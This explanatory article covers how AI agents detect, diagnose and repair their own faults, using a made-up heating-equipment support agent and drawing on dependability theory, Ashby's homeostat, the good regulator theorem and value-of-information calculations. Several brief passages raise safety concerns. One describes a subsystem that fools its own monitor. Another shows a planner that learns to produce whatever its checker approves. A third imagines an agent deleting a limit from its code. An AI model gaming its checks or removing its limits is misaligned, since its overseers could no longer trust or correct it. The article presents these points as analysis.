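# Self-monitoring and self-correction in self-improving AI agents

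## What does it mean for an agent to monitor and repair itself?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent monitors itself when some part of it checks for signs that its own workings have gone wrong, and it repairs itself when it changes those workings so that the fault does not recur. Engineers had studied how to detect and repair faults in computers and industrial plant for decades before language-model agents appeared, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. Unlike most of those machines, current agents can often rewrite the part of themselves that failed.

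Most agents in 2026 are built around a large language model, a neural network that reads a description of the situation and proposes what to do. The model is surrounded by ordinary software, which *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital office work, calls the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, keeps the memory and handles errors. Such a system usually has identifiable subsystems, parts that each have their own job and can be changed or replaced without changing the rest.

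The example throughout is an imaginary agent that a maker of heating equipment uses to answer technicians' questions. Its retriever searches the company's manuals and returns the pages that seem relevant. Its planner decides what to look up and drafts an answer from those pages. Its checker compares the draft with the pages and either releases the answer or sends it back. Real systems have a similar structure. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a system for long programming jobs with a planner, a generator that produces the work and an evaluator that grades it. The evaluator's designer had to turn loose judgements, such as whether a design is good, into concrete criteria before it could grade reliably.

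### Faults and alarms

Suppose the company reissues its manuals in a new format that stores each edition's date in a different field. The retriever used that date to put the newest edition first. Now it returns last year's pages, and a technician gets the wrong pressure setting for a boiler. Nobody changed the retriever's code, and every search finishes without an error message.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, divides such a mishap into fault, error and failure. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service, here when the wrong setting reaches the technician. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here the outdated page in the planner's working memory. A fault is the cause of the error, here a ranking rule that no longer fits the manuals.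 A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, so questions about boilers whose manuals have not changed still get correct answers. Errors can also spread from one component to another, as when the planner receives the old page and, though working correctly, produces a wrong draft.

The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable condition. This definition works for a pump whose data sheet specifies the acceptable condition, but learning agents seldom have such a specification. Here, "fault" therefore means a state of a subsystem, or a mismatch between it and the environment, that lowers the agent's performance. Applying this definition requires measuring performance and choosing a reference level. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng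 and Kersting (2026) tested programs written by AI agents and counted a program as failing when a change in its environment reduced its original score by more than half. Using thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 instead changed their results little.

A check is one test of a subsystem or its results, such as comparing the date on a retrieved page with the newest edition on file. A monitor runs checks and determines when to raise an alarm, a signal that something needs attention. This distinction matters because a single odd reading rarely justifies an alarm. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, a check written by an agent counted as broken only after the evidence had contradicted it at least three times, and more often than confirmed it.

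A monitor can miss a fault, or it can raise a false alarm when there is no fault. The checker in the example misses the retriever's fault because it compares the draft with the retrieved pages, finds that they agree, and releases the answer. The check works as designed but covers the wrong relation. The checker would raise a false alarm if it rejected a correct draft because the planner had converted the manual's kilopascals to bar. An alarm can also point to a real but harmless change that needs no repair, such as a new typeface in the manuals.

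### Correction, repair and improvement

The heating agent's responses to trouble differ in how long they last and what they achieve. If the planner's draft leaves out a safety step that is on the retrieved page, and the planner adds it after the checker sends the draft back, that is self-correction. This answer is now right, but the planner may drop the same step tomorrow. If the agent rewrites the retriever's ranking rule so that it reads the date from the new field, that is self-repair, a lasting change that removes a fault. If the agent then builds a search over technicians' past repair reports that lets it answer questions it never could before, that is self-improvement, a lasting change that raises performance above its earlier level. The same change can be both repair and improvement. For example, fixing a retriever that had ranked editions wrongly since its first day would make it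 better than it had ever been.

Restarting an agent does not repair it, because any fault in its code remains. *Wactorz* (2026) describes a system whose agents run on code written by a language model. When an agent crashes, a supervisor restarts it with the same code and reloads its saved state. When the code keeps producing errors as it runs, the system sends the code and the error report back to the language model, which rewrites the code. The system then saves the new version so that it survives a reboot. Only the rewrite is self-repair, but restarts are still useful because the cause of a crash often lies outside the agent, such as a service that is temporarily down.

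Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, put the difference between passing and lasting change into symbols. They write the agent at time $t$ as a pair,

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters of the model, the numbers that training sets, and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold, their name for the harness: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Beside this pair the agent has a working state $X_t$, with its intermediate plans and short-term notes, which it usually discards at the end of a task. Self-correction changes only $X_t$. Self-improvement changes the pair itself:

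$$A_{t+1} = U\big(A_{1:t},\ E(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\ \Sigma_t,\ C_t)\big).$$

In the formula, the policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, which the model and the scaffold jointly determine. $C_t$ is the setting in which the agent works, such as a stream of users' questions. The procedure $E$ runs the policy in that setting and produces a signal to learn from, which may be a record of outcomes, a critique, a test result or a proposed edit. $\Sigma_t$ appears a second time because the agent may also inspect its scaffold directly. The operator $U$ uses this signal and the agent's present and past versions $A_{1:t}$ to make a durable change to the parameters or the scaffold, though the agent may undo it later. For the heating agent, $E$ might collect a week of answers with the technicians' complaints attached, and $U$ might edit the ranking rule. Ren and colleagues note that changes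 to the scaffold are usually quicker and easier to reverse, while retraining the model takes more computation and alters its behaviour everywhere.

The equation requires that the signal come from the agent's own execution and that the change last, but not that the change be good. An agent that broke its own retriever in response to a misleading complaint would satisfy it. Improvement in the ordinary sense requires a further condition, such as $J(A_{t+1}) > J(A_t)$, where $J$ is performance on the goal, and an agent often can't measure $J$ reliably. It also matters a great deal whether the signal is used to keep some variable within preset bounds or to evaluate the agent against its goal.

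The operator $U$ belongs to the agent's meta-level, the processes that evaluate or change its other processes. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) describe a meta-level that monitors, evaluates and regulates a learning process beneath it. They want agents to adapt this level themselves and rely less on procedures that people programmed.

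### The repair cycle

Repair takes four steps. The agent detects that something is wrong, locates the subsystem responsible, changes it, and tests whether the change worked.

In an early proposal for AI, *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis suggested that an agent should notice an anomaly, assess it and guide a solution into place, if necessary by changing its own decision-making components. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. Comparing its position with its expected progress would have given it a first hint of trouble. Another is a satellite that was commanded to turn away from Earth but not to turn back, so it could receive no further commands. An expectation of regular contact with Earth might have saved it.

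The final test is standard practice in dependable computing. Avižienis and colleagues divide fault removal during development into verification, diagnosis and correction, and then call for repeating the verification, because removing one fault can introduce another. Xu and colleagues describe a similar loop for current agents, in which a problem goes back to the capability it concerns, followed by a repair and a recheck. For instance, missing evidence goes back to perception, and a changed precondition goes back to planning.

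If the agent misses the fault, the other steps never begin. Cao and colleagues documented this in programs that add and remove servers as demand changes. The AI agent Codex wrote the programs, along with checks meant to detect when they stopped working, and the programs then ran without it. When the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed 64% of the resulting failures. Yet when they called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired every failure the checks had missed.

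An agent that detects a problem but blames the wrong part may cause new damage. If users complain about wrong settings, the planner seems to be at fault because it wrote the answers. But rewriting the planner's instructions leaves the faulty retriever unchanged and may break a planner that worked. Working out which part of a system is responsible for the overall result is called the credit assignment problem. An agent can sometimes act without solving it. Anderson and Perlis point out that an agent that knows only that something is wrong can ask for help, try things at random or turn to other work.

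Repair can also fail. In the server task, two weaker models from the study by Cao and colleagues often could not fix their programs even when called, so a better alarm would not have helped them much.

An agent needs a sound test to tell a repair from a lucky second attempt. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, took runs that a monitor had flagged, rolled each one back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and reran it from there. This rescued 45% of the failures. Simply making a new attempt rescued 16%, so crediting the method with every rescue would overstate its effect by about half. The method corrects the current run without changing the agent, but testing a lasting repair requires the same kind of comparison. The test must also check whether the output is correct, because a recovered run can appear normal and still produce a wrong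 answer. In a benchmark with injected faults, *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports no silent failures when a verifier guided the recovery, whereas methods without a verifier more often returned plausible but wrong answers.

Because each step depends on the one before it, moderate weaknesses compound. If an agent detects 80% of its faults, locates 80% of those it detects and repairs 80% of those it locates, it removes $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8$, or about 51%, of them. A good test lets the agent reject bad repairs and try again, but does not raise that percentage by itself.

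### An agent inside its own world

An agent that repairs itself has to test its parts using tools that depend on the agent, whereas a mechanic can test an engine with instruments that do not depend on the engine. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. His brain is not part of the game, so he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as indivisible. Emmy plays real life, so she is inside the world she is trying to influence, smaller than it, and made of the same material.

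Much of the theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. Its best-known formal model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. More recent theory moves toward Emmy's case. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts AIXI so that the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

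Only an agent with parts, like Emmy, can repair itself, because it can change one part and keep the others. But Emmy is too small to hold a detailed model of her world, which includes herself. A software agent can store a copy of its own source code, but it cannot run a complete simulation of itself alongside its other work, so its monitor can examine only some of its internal activity. The monitor is also not independent of the parts it examines. If the heating agent's planner and checker call the same language model, and that model misreads pressure tables, the planner may copy a wrong figure and the checker may approve it.

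An agent's parts can also work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, the second may do best by fooling the first. They concede that treating the two as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic. A milder version of the problem can arise without that assumption if the planner learns from the checker's approvals, because the planner will then produce more of whatever gets approved, whether or not the answers are right.

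Demski and Garrabrant leave open how Emmy can be sure that the changes she makes to herself will help. In discussing how an agent should repair contradictory beliefs, Anderson and Perlis borrow the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a boat whose sailors must replace its planks one at a time while under way. The image also fits an agent's subsystems, since the agent can come to distrust any one of them, but only by relying on some of the others.

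How far this applies to the software agents of 2026 is debatable. *Embedded Agency* sets out conceptual puzzles and warns against inferring a particular failure of AI systems from each one. Present agents also have help that Emmy lacks. Their developers can run a copy in a closed test environment, compare it with last month's version and keep the test questions out of its reach, which comes fairly close to examining the agent from outside. Much of that help disappears when the agent works alone. The programs in the study by Cao and colleagues had reached high scores while their author could see every failure, and the misses came afterwards, when the only monitoring came from the programs' own checks.

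## How does regulatory feedback differ from goal-directed feedback?

Feedback uses a system's results to adjust what the system does next. Regulatory feedback follows a preset rule to keep a variable within preset bounds. The checks in Codex's server programs resembled this, since they tested only for what Codex had specified beforehand. In goal-directed feedback, an agent chooses or changes its response based on the expected effect on a goal, as Codex did when it returned to repair the programs.

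This contrast involves both whether the target is fixed and whether the response is fixed. People often treat these as one question, but a system can keep the same target forever and still change its response a great deal.

### Fixed targets and fixed responses

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, give regulation an exact definition. They treat a controller and its environment as one coupled system. Its state is a pair $(x, y)$, with $x$ for the controller and $y$ for the environment, and a function $h$ turns each state into the next. An observer picks a good set $G$ of acceptable states. For a thermostat, $G$ might contain every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The controller is a good regulator if there is a set $R$ of states such that

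$$R \neq \emptyset, \qquad R \subseteq G, \qquad (x,y) \in R \;\Rightarrow\; h(x,y) \in R.$$

This means that the system stays acceptable forever from at least one starting state. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses $G$ and that it is not a physical property of the device. Their definition also does not specify how the device must respond. Both a thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and a device that learned from experience when to switch it on can satisfy the definition.

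An ordinary thermostat has a fixed target and a fixed response. The homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, also has a fixed target, which is to keep four variables near the centre of their range. But its response can change, because the machine rewires itself at random when one of the variables strays too far.

A reinforcement learner is a program that receives a number, called the reward, after its actions and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. If the designers never change the rule that produces the reward, the learner's target is as fixed as the thermostat's, though its behaviour may change greatly.

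Some agents also revise their subgoals. Suppose the heating agent's goal is for technicians to get correct answers. Its planner first looks for the newest manual page on a valve, finds that the manual doesn't cover that valve, and looks for a past repair report instead. The agent changes its subgoal because it expects the new one to serve the main goal better.

| System | Target | Response |
|---|---|---|
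| Thermostat | Fixed temperature band | Fixed rule |
| Homeostat | Fixed bounds on four variables | Changes at random when a variable leaves its bounds |
| Reinforcement learner | Fixed reward rule | Changes towards actions with higher expected reward |
| Agent that revises subgoals | Fixed main goal, changeable subgoals | Changes by expected effect on the main goal |

Of these, only the thermostat uses purely regulatory feedback. The reinforcement learner and the agent with changeable subgoals are goal-directed. The homeostat is in between because its response changes, but without any estimate of what the change will do. The remaining combination, a changing target with a fixed response, is also common, as when a timer lowers a thermostat's setting at night.

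A thermostat wired backwards will keep heating a room that is already too hot, whereas a learner with a fixed reward can often relearn sensible behaviour. Neither can detect that its target was a poor choice.

### Purpose in the 1943 classification

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics, draws the distinction differently, classifying behaviour by what an outside observer can see of it. It calls behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition, meaning a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move towards no final position.

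Rosenblueth and colleagues then divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for such correction. They call behaviour that is corrected teleological. Its feedback is negative, meaning that the remaining error restrains the action. Teleological behaviour may also be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source of a stimulus. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

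By this scheme, a thermostat is purposeful because the gap between the actual and the set temperature controls it. In the terms used here, it is regulatory, and so is the torpedo if its steering rule never changes. Prediction alone does not make feedback goal-directed. A gunsight that uses a fixed formula to aim ahead of an aircraft predicts where the aircraft will be, but it does not compare one response with another. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "purpose" broadly because scientists had abandoned the idea, which seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. Defining purpose as control by error avoided that problem.

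The paper also describes how negative feedback goes wrong. A machine that overshoots a moving light receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. The paper compares this to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake increasingly as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

A simple model shows when this happens. If a system corrects an error $e_t$ by an amount $k e_t$, the error that remains is

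$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

With $k$ between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, it changes sign each time but still shrinks, and above 2 it grows. A self-repairing agent can overcorrect in the same way. If technicians complain that the heating agent's answers are too long and it cuts three times as much as it should, they will next complain that the answers are too short, and the new error will be twice the original.

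### Ashby's second loop

A thermostat cannot cope with a reversed connection because it cannot alter its response rule. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a purely mechanical system could do so. His standard example is a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or stalk them. Later it settles at a distance where it is neither too hot nor too cold. No inborn reflex specifies this behaviour in detail, so something in the kitten must have changed for the better.

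Ashby's ultrastability uses two feedback loops. In the fast loop, the animal and its surroundings act on each other while the wiring stays constant. The slower loop runs through the essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits if the animal is to survive. The wiring changes only when one of these variables reaches a critical value. Part of it then jumps to a new setting, and the fast loop continues under the new arrangement. The jumps repeat until an arrangement brings the variable back within limits. The system has then selected a workable response without representing what was wrong with the earlier ones.

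In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a lecture on Ashby's theory, Di Paolo (2006) questions the idea of an essential variable, asking how it can go out of bounds without killing the animal if it is essential. Ashby partly answers this by placing his critical values inside the lethal limits, so that rewiring starts before the variable reaches those limits. But evolution or a designer has to place the critical values correctly. Setting an alarm threshold in a software agent raises the same problem.

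Ashby tested this reasoning with the homeostat. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet and sends the other units a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre, so every magnet affects the others. A stepping switch in each unit sets how strongly, and in which direction, incoming current acts. Ashby took the switch values from a printed table of random numbers. Each switch has 25 positions, which gives $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch moves to the next position every two or three seconds until the magnet returns.

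In one run, Ashby connected a single unit to itself, then reversed the connection so that the current drove the magnet away instead of steadying it. The switch stepped once and by chance reached a stable setting. After a second reversal, the machine went through three unstable settings before the fourth held. Ashby also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not considered when he built the machine. The machine found a setting that kept it stable with the fibre in place, but it became unstable when he removed the fibre. The repair had depended on a temporary condition, as a software agent's repair may depend on a temporary quirk in its data.

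The homeostat looks flexible to an observer who watches only its magnets. Ashby points out that an observer who also counts the switches as variables sees a single permanent pattern of behaviour, like that of any ordinary stable machine. Whether a response is fixed therefore depends on the level being described. Here, "fixed response" means that the rule linking readings to actions does not change. The homeostat changes that rule by following another rule, which it cannot change.

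### Why blind search scales badly

The interval between trials limits such a machine. If it is too short, the machine abandons good settings before their effects show, and if it is too long, bad settings do damage. A far greater problem is finding one setting that meets several demands at once.

Ashby supposes that a random setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, that these chances are independent, and that the machine needs one second on average to find a stable setting for one environment. For a setting that suits $N$ environments, the average search time is then

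$$t = \tfrac{1}{10}\cdot 10^{N} \text{ seconds.}$$

Three environments take about a minute and a half, and twenty take 3.2 billion centuries. The same arithmetic applies to parts. If twenty subsystems must all be right in the same trial, and each trial resets all of them, the machine will in practice never succeed.

If the machine could instead keep every part that worked and continue with the others, twenty successes at one second each would take about twenty seconds. To do this, it must be able to detect which parts worked, and changing one part must not spoil another. Ashby's homeostat meets neither condition. It shows no partial success, and when it adapts to a new environment it usually destroys its adaptation to the old one, whereas a child who learns two times three still knows two times two. Ashby concluded that adaptation needs independence between parts as well as connection. His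 example of missing independence is a learner driver who cannot change gear without steering towards the pavement.

### Regulation without a central monitor

*Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems* (Mitchell, 2005) describes how the immune system also searches at random but keeps its partial successes. Every day the body makes about ten million new lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, each with receptors of a randomly generated shape. A lymphocyte becomes active when enough of its receptors bind strongly to an invader and similarly bound cells signal it to proceed. It then releases antibodies and multiplies in a lymph node, where its offspring mutate at a high rate. Offspring that fail to bind die, and those that bind best reproduce the most. The body runs trillions of these trials in parallel, improving on partial matches while new random lymphocytes continue to try shapes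 that have not yet matched an invader.

No cell oversees this process, but the system still needs some control over its strength because the inflammation it causes also harms the body. The theorist Lee Segel proposed that separate molecules signal damage by invaders, the killing of invaders, and damage by the immune system itself. The first two signals would raise immune activity nearby and the third would lower it, by changing the local concentration of cytokines, the chemicals immune cells use to influence one another. Mitchell reports that nobody had definitively identified these hypothetical molecules, though Segel had plausible candidates, including one that inflamed tissue produces and that dampens the immune response around it.

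The evidence on ants is more direct, because biologists can disturb a nest and count the workers at each task. Deborah Gordon studied red harvester ants, which divide themselves among foraging, nest maintenance, patrolling and refuse work. When she put toothpicks around a nest, the number of maintenance workers rose. No ant gives orders or knows how many ants are doing each task. Gordon proposes that ants detect each other's tasks from chemical traces on their bodies, and that an ant becomes more likely to take up a task when it meets many ants doing it. This would explain why older colonies responded more reliably than young ones, although the individual ants were the same age. Older colonies are larger, so each ant meets more others and gets a better sample of what the colony is doing.

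Mitchell calls this self-awareness, which she defines as information in a system about its global state that feeds back to control its low-level parts. She expects critics to prefer the term "self-regulation" and asks them to specify what the brain has beyond self-regulation. "Self-regulation" is the more modest term and covers everything in her examples.

Both systems show that regulation doesn't need a central monitor. But this works partly because they have many parts to sample, and an agent with a retriever, a planner and a checker has too few. An ant colony also cannot examine its own rule for switching tasks. If the rule no longer suits the surroundings, the ants keep following it, and only natural selection can correct it.

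### Does a good regulator need a model?

An ant's rule for switching tasks contains no model of the colony. But Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that good regulation requires a model, and people still cite their theorem as proof that any successful controller, including the brain, must contain a model of its world.

The theorem concerns a system with random states $S$, a regulator with responses $R$, and an outcome $Z = \psi(R, S)$ that the two determine together. In a heated house, $S$ might be the weather, $R$ the heating and $Z$ the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

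$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k),$$

which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower value. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping $h: S \to R$, so that each state of the system always gets the same response.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives different responses in the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can use just one of them without changing the outcome, which gives a mapping from states to responses.

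*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In one state, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Overall, the two outcomes have probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that produces the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

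The result depends on several assumptions. The probabilities of the system's states must stay constant, or at least change slowly. $R$ and $S$ must fully determine the outcome. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to $S$ itself, which amounts to perfect knowledge of the system. The word "simplest" is also necessary, because Conant and Ashby accept that other regulators may do equally well without following a mapping, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

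The main criticism is that the theorem uses the word "model" too loosely. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the paper "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. The theorem requires only that the response be a function of the state, so a regulator that copies its input to its output qualifies. Harwood notes that in some set-ups, a regulator that always gives the same response also qualifies. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that such a definition applies even to systems that use no internal model. A regulator can also achieve low entropy without reaching its target. For example, a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 °F, a case Harwood borrows from an earlier commentator, would have very low entropy.

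Wentworth also works out when a regulator must hold a model. Suppose it receives some data early, learns only later which of many possible tasks it faces, and must store as little as possible while still making optimal decisions. If the possible tasks are varied enough that every difference in belief about the system matters to at least one of them, what it stores must be equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states given the early data. A thermostat has only one task, so it doesn't need to store this information. The heating agent may get any question about a boiler after reading its service history, so it comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

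Virgo and colleagues defend the original slogan in another way. They prove that an observer can interpret any regulator that is good by their definition as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial, as in their example of a doorstop, which holds a door open merely by being there. An observer can say the doorstop believes that the door is in an acceptable position, and this belief never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one, by contrast, has beliefs that respond to every clue. Many systems lie between these two, so knowing that a regulator "has a model" in this sense is little help in predicting how it will cope when its circumstances change.

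### The bladder example

Animals combine fixed responses with model-based ones, and a single signal sometimes triggers both. Byrnes (2025), in *Re SMTM*, gives the example of a full bladder. Stretch receptors send signals about the bladder's state to an innate control circuit. The circuit triggers involuntary adjustments, such as relaxing the bladder wall. It also makes the person aware of the feeling, makes it unpleasant and makes it hard to think about anything else, so the person looks for a bathroom.

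Relaxing the bladder wall and searching for a bathroom both help keep the bladder within its limits. The relaxation is close to a reflex and works the same way in any building. The search draws on what the person knows, such as where the signs usually are and whether a café will let a stranger in. Here, the relaxation is regulatory feedback and the search is goal-directed feedback, although the same receptors start both.

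Byrnes, who studies the brain with the safety of future AI in mind, was replying to *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of essays by Slime Mold Time Mold. The series explains the mind as a collection of control systems called governors, which include ones for thirst, pain and fear. In this account, the governors jointly determine what a person does, with stronger ones having more influence. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suppress all behaviours until one is selected, then release it.

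Byrnes agrees that innate drives exist and matter, but argues that the governors contribute to a reward signal rather than vote on actions. In his account, a single learning system uses that signal to plan for all of them. Each governor then only has to register how well its own variable is doing, whereas voting would require it to judge which actions would help it.

Slime Mold Time Mold argues that a mind built on "value" soon has problems. A glass of water is worth a lot in the desert but little on the shore of a lake, and a heavy down coat is welcome in Saskatchewan in January but unbearable in an Arizona summer. These examples are evidence against giving an object or action a permanent value, but not against a reward that depends on the state of the body. Byrnes makes this reply about doughnuts, arguing that eating one when hungry and eating one when full are different events, which the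 brain can value differently.

Byrnes's best evidence is that people sometimes decline a drink now to avoid needing a bathroom later. The bladder is comfortable when they decline, so its governor has no error to correct and, it seems, nothing to vote for. A planner that predicts future discomfort can account for the choice. Slime Mold Time Mold could answer that governors also bid on errors they predict, and Byrnes allows that he may have misunderstood this part of their theory. He also points out that people learn many things, such as spelling, that belong to no particular governor. Neither observation settles how the brain is wired, and Byrnes admits that he prefers his account partly because he can trace it through known brain structures. The drink example matters more than the anatomy to someone designing an agent, because it shows that acting before any regulated variable changes requires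 prediction, wherever in the system the prediction takes place.

### Strengths, and failures on novel disturbances

Regulatory feedback suits quantities that can be either too high or too low. Byrnes's examples are sweating and the stock in a warehouse. Once its response is well tuned, a regulator is fast and needs few resources and no model, and its designers can often predict how it will behave. In the heating agent, it could limit the number of searches per question or the time the planner spends on a draft. Regulatory feedback can't help the agent decide how to fix the retriever, because nobody can list the right response to every possible fault beforehand.

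Goal-directed feedback lets an agent find responses that nobody listed in advance, but it takes more resources than regulatory feedback and its results are harder to predict. Byrnes quotes Slime Mold Time Mold's view that reward maximisers are always unstable while control systems can be very stable, but he does not think this offers a way to make powerful AI safe. He argues that developers want systems that plan creatively towards open-ended goals and will build them anyway. An agent that can edit its own code might also delete a limit that gets in its way.

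Regulators can also differ in what triggers them. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to the error's cause. A cow's brain generates more heat if the blood cools, but ordinarily the skin senses cold air and the body responds before that happens, so the error-driven reflex is only a backup. The heating agent could likewise test its retriever whenever the company reissues a manual, instead of waiting for a technician to report a wrong setting. But someone must already know which causes to watch for.

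A fixed response can make an unforeseen disturbance worse. Ashby imagines an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons are reversed. After a small roll, it steers further into the roll until the aircraft is lost. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but the growing deviation would trigger changes in the homeostat's wiring until one of them levelled the plane.

Di Paolo obtained a similar recovery in simulated robots. He evolved robots with normal vision to approach a light while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. When he swapped their left and right sensors, the activity went out of bounds and the connections between neurons began to change, until eventually the robots approached the light again. Di Paolo presents this as adaptation without a task, since the essential variables were internal. The robots presumably recovered because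 evolution had favoured those in which keeping activity within bounds and approaching the light went together.

Random rewiring fails when danger arrives without warning. If passing through a harmless-looking state releases a powerful spring, the homeostat will do nothing to avoid that state. Random rewiring also fails when a disturbance doesn't affect the monitored variable. Animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but they swallow a tasteless poison. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. The heating agent likewise cannot correct its retriever's fault, because the fault doesn't push any monitored variable past its limit.

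A goal-directed agent may do better here, because it can look for the cause of a fall in performance that crosses no set limit. But it chooses actions by their predicted effects, and a new kind of disturbance can make those predictions wrong. If the planner still assumes that the first page returned is the newest, it will predict good results from rewriting its instructions and poor results from changing the retriever. Its measure of the goal can also mislead it. Suppose the agent judges itself by the number of complaints, and technicians who have received wrong settings stop using it. Complaints then fall, and the agent reinforces its most recent change. A simple lower limit on the number of questions per day would trigger an alarm, if someone had set one.

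## When is it worth checking a subsystem?

Checking that the number of questions per day stays above a minimum takes almost no resources. But most checks take time, computing power or a person's attention, and an agent that tested every part before every answer would do little else. So running a check is an action like any other, with an expected benefit to weigh against the resources it uses.

### The value of information

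In the 1960s, Ronald Howard worked out how to price a piece of information by how much it improves a decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends this information value theory from facts about the outside world to results that an agent obtains by thinking. A check on a subsystem fits the same scheme. If the agent chooses among actions $a$ with utility $U(a)$, and the check returns a result $r$, then the check is worth

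$$V = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid r]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - c,$$

where $c$ is its cost. The first term is what the agent expects to achieve if it sees the result before choosing, and the second is what it expects if it chooses now.

Suppose that 5% of the pages the heating agent retrieves are outdated, and that an answer from an outdated page wastes an hour of a technician's time. Comparing the page's date with the newest edition takes one minute, and fetching the right page takes another five. Without the check, the expected loss is 3 minutes per question. The check takes 1 minute every time and leads to 5 more in one case out of twenty, or 1.25 minutes on average, so it saves 1.75 minutes per question. It would take more time than it saves if fewer than about 1.8% of pages were outdated.

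A check is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does next. If the heating agent had no access to newer editions and had to answer anyway, learning that a page was old would not help it. This is rarer than it sounds, because an agent that cannot repair a fault can often still warn the technician or hand the question to a person.

An unreliable check can also be worthless because its alarms are too often false to justify acting on them. For example, a faster check might take half a minute, catch 80% of outdated pages and wrongly flag 20% of current ones. Since most pages are current, most of its alarms are false, and a flagged page has only a 17% chance of being outdated. Ignoring an alarm therefore loses about 10 minutes on average. If the agent can respond with a five-minute search, it should do so, and the check saves more time than it takes. If its only remedy is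 to have an engineer spend fifteen minutes confirming the answer, it should ignore the alarm, which makes running the check pointless.

### The best interval for scheduled checks

Some faults give no sign until somebody looks, so the agent has to look at regular intervals. Let each check cost $c$, let faults arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, and let an unnoticed fault cost $L$ per hour. If the agent checks every $T$ hours, it pays $c/T$ per hour for the checks. A fault is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for $T/2$ hours on average. The total cost per hour is about

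$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda L T}{2}.$$

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c/T^2 = \lambda L/2$, and so

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}.$$

If a check takes 1 minute, a fault occurs once every 200 hours on average, and the agent loses 30 minutes for every hour a fault persists, the best interval between checks is about 3.7 hours. The agent then loses about 0.55 minutes per hour, half to checking and half to faults.

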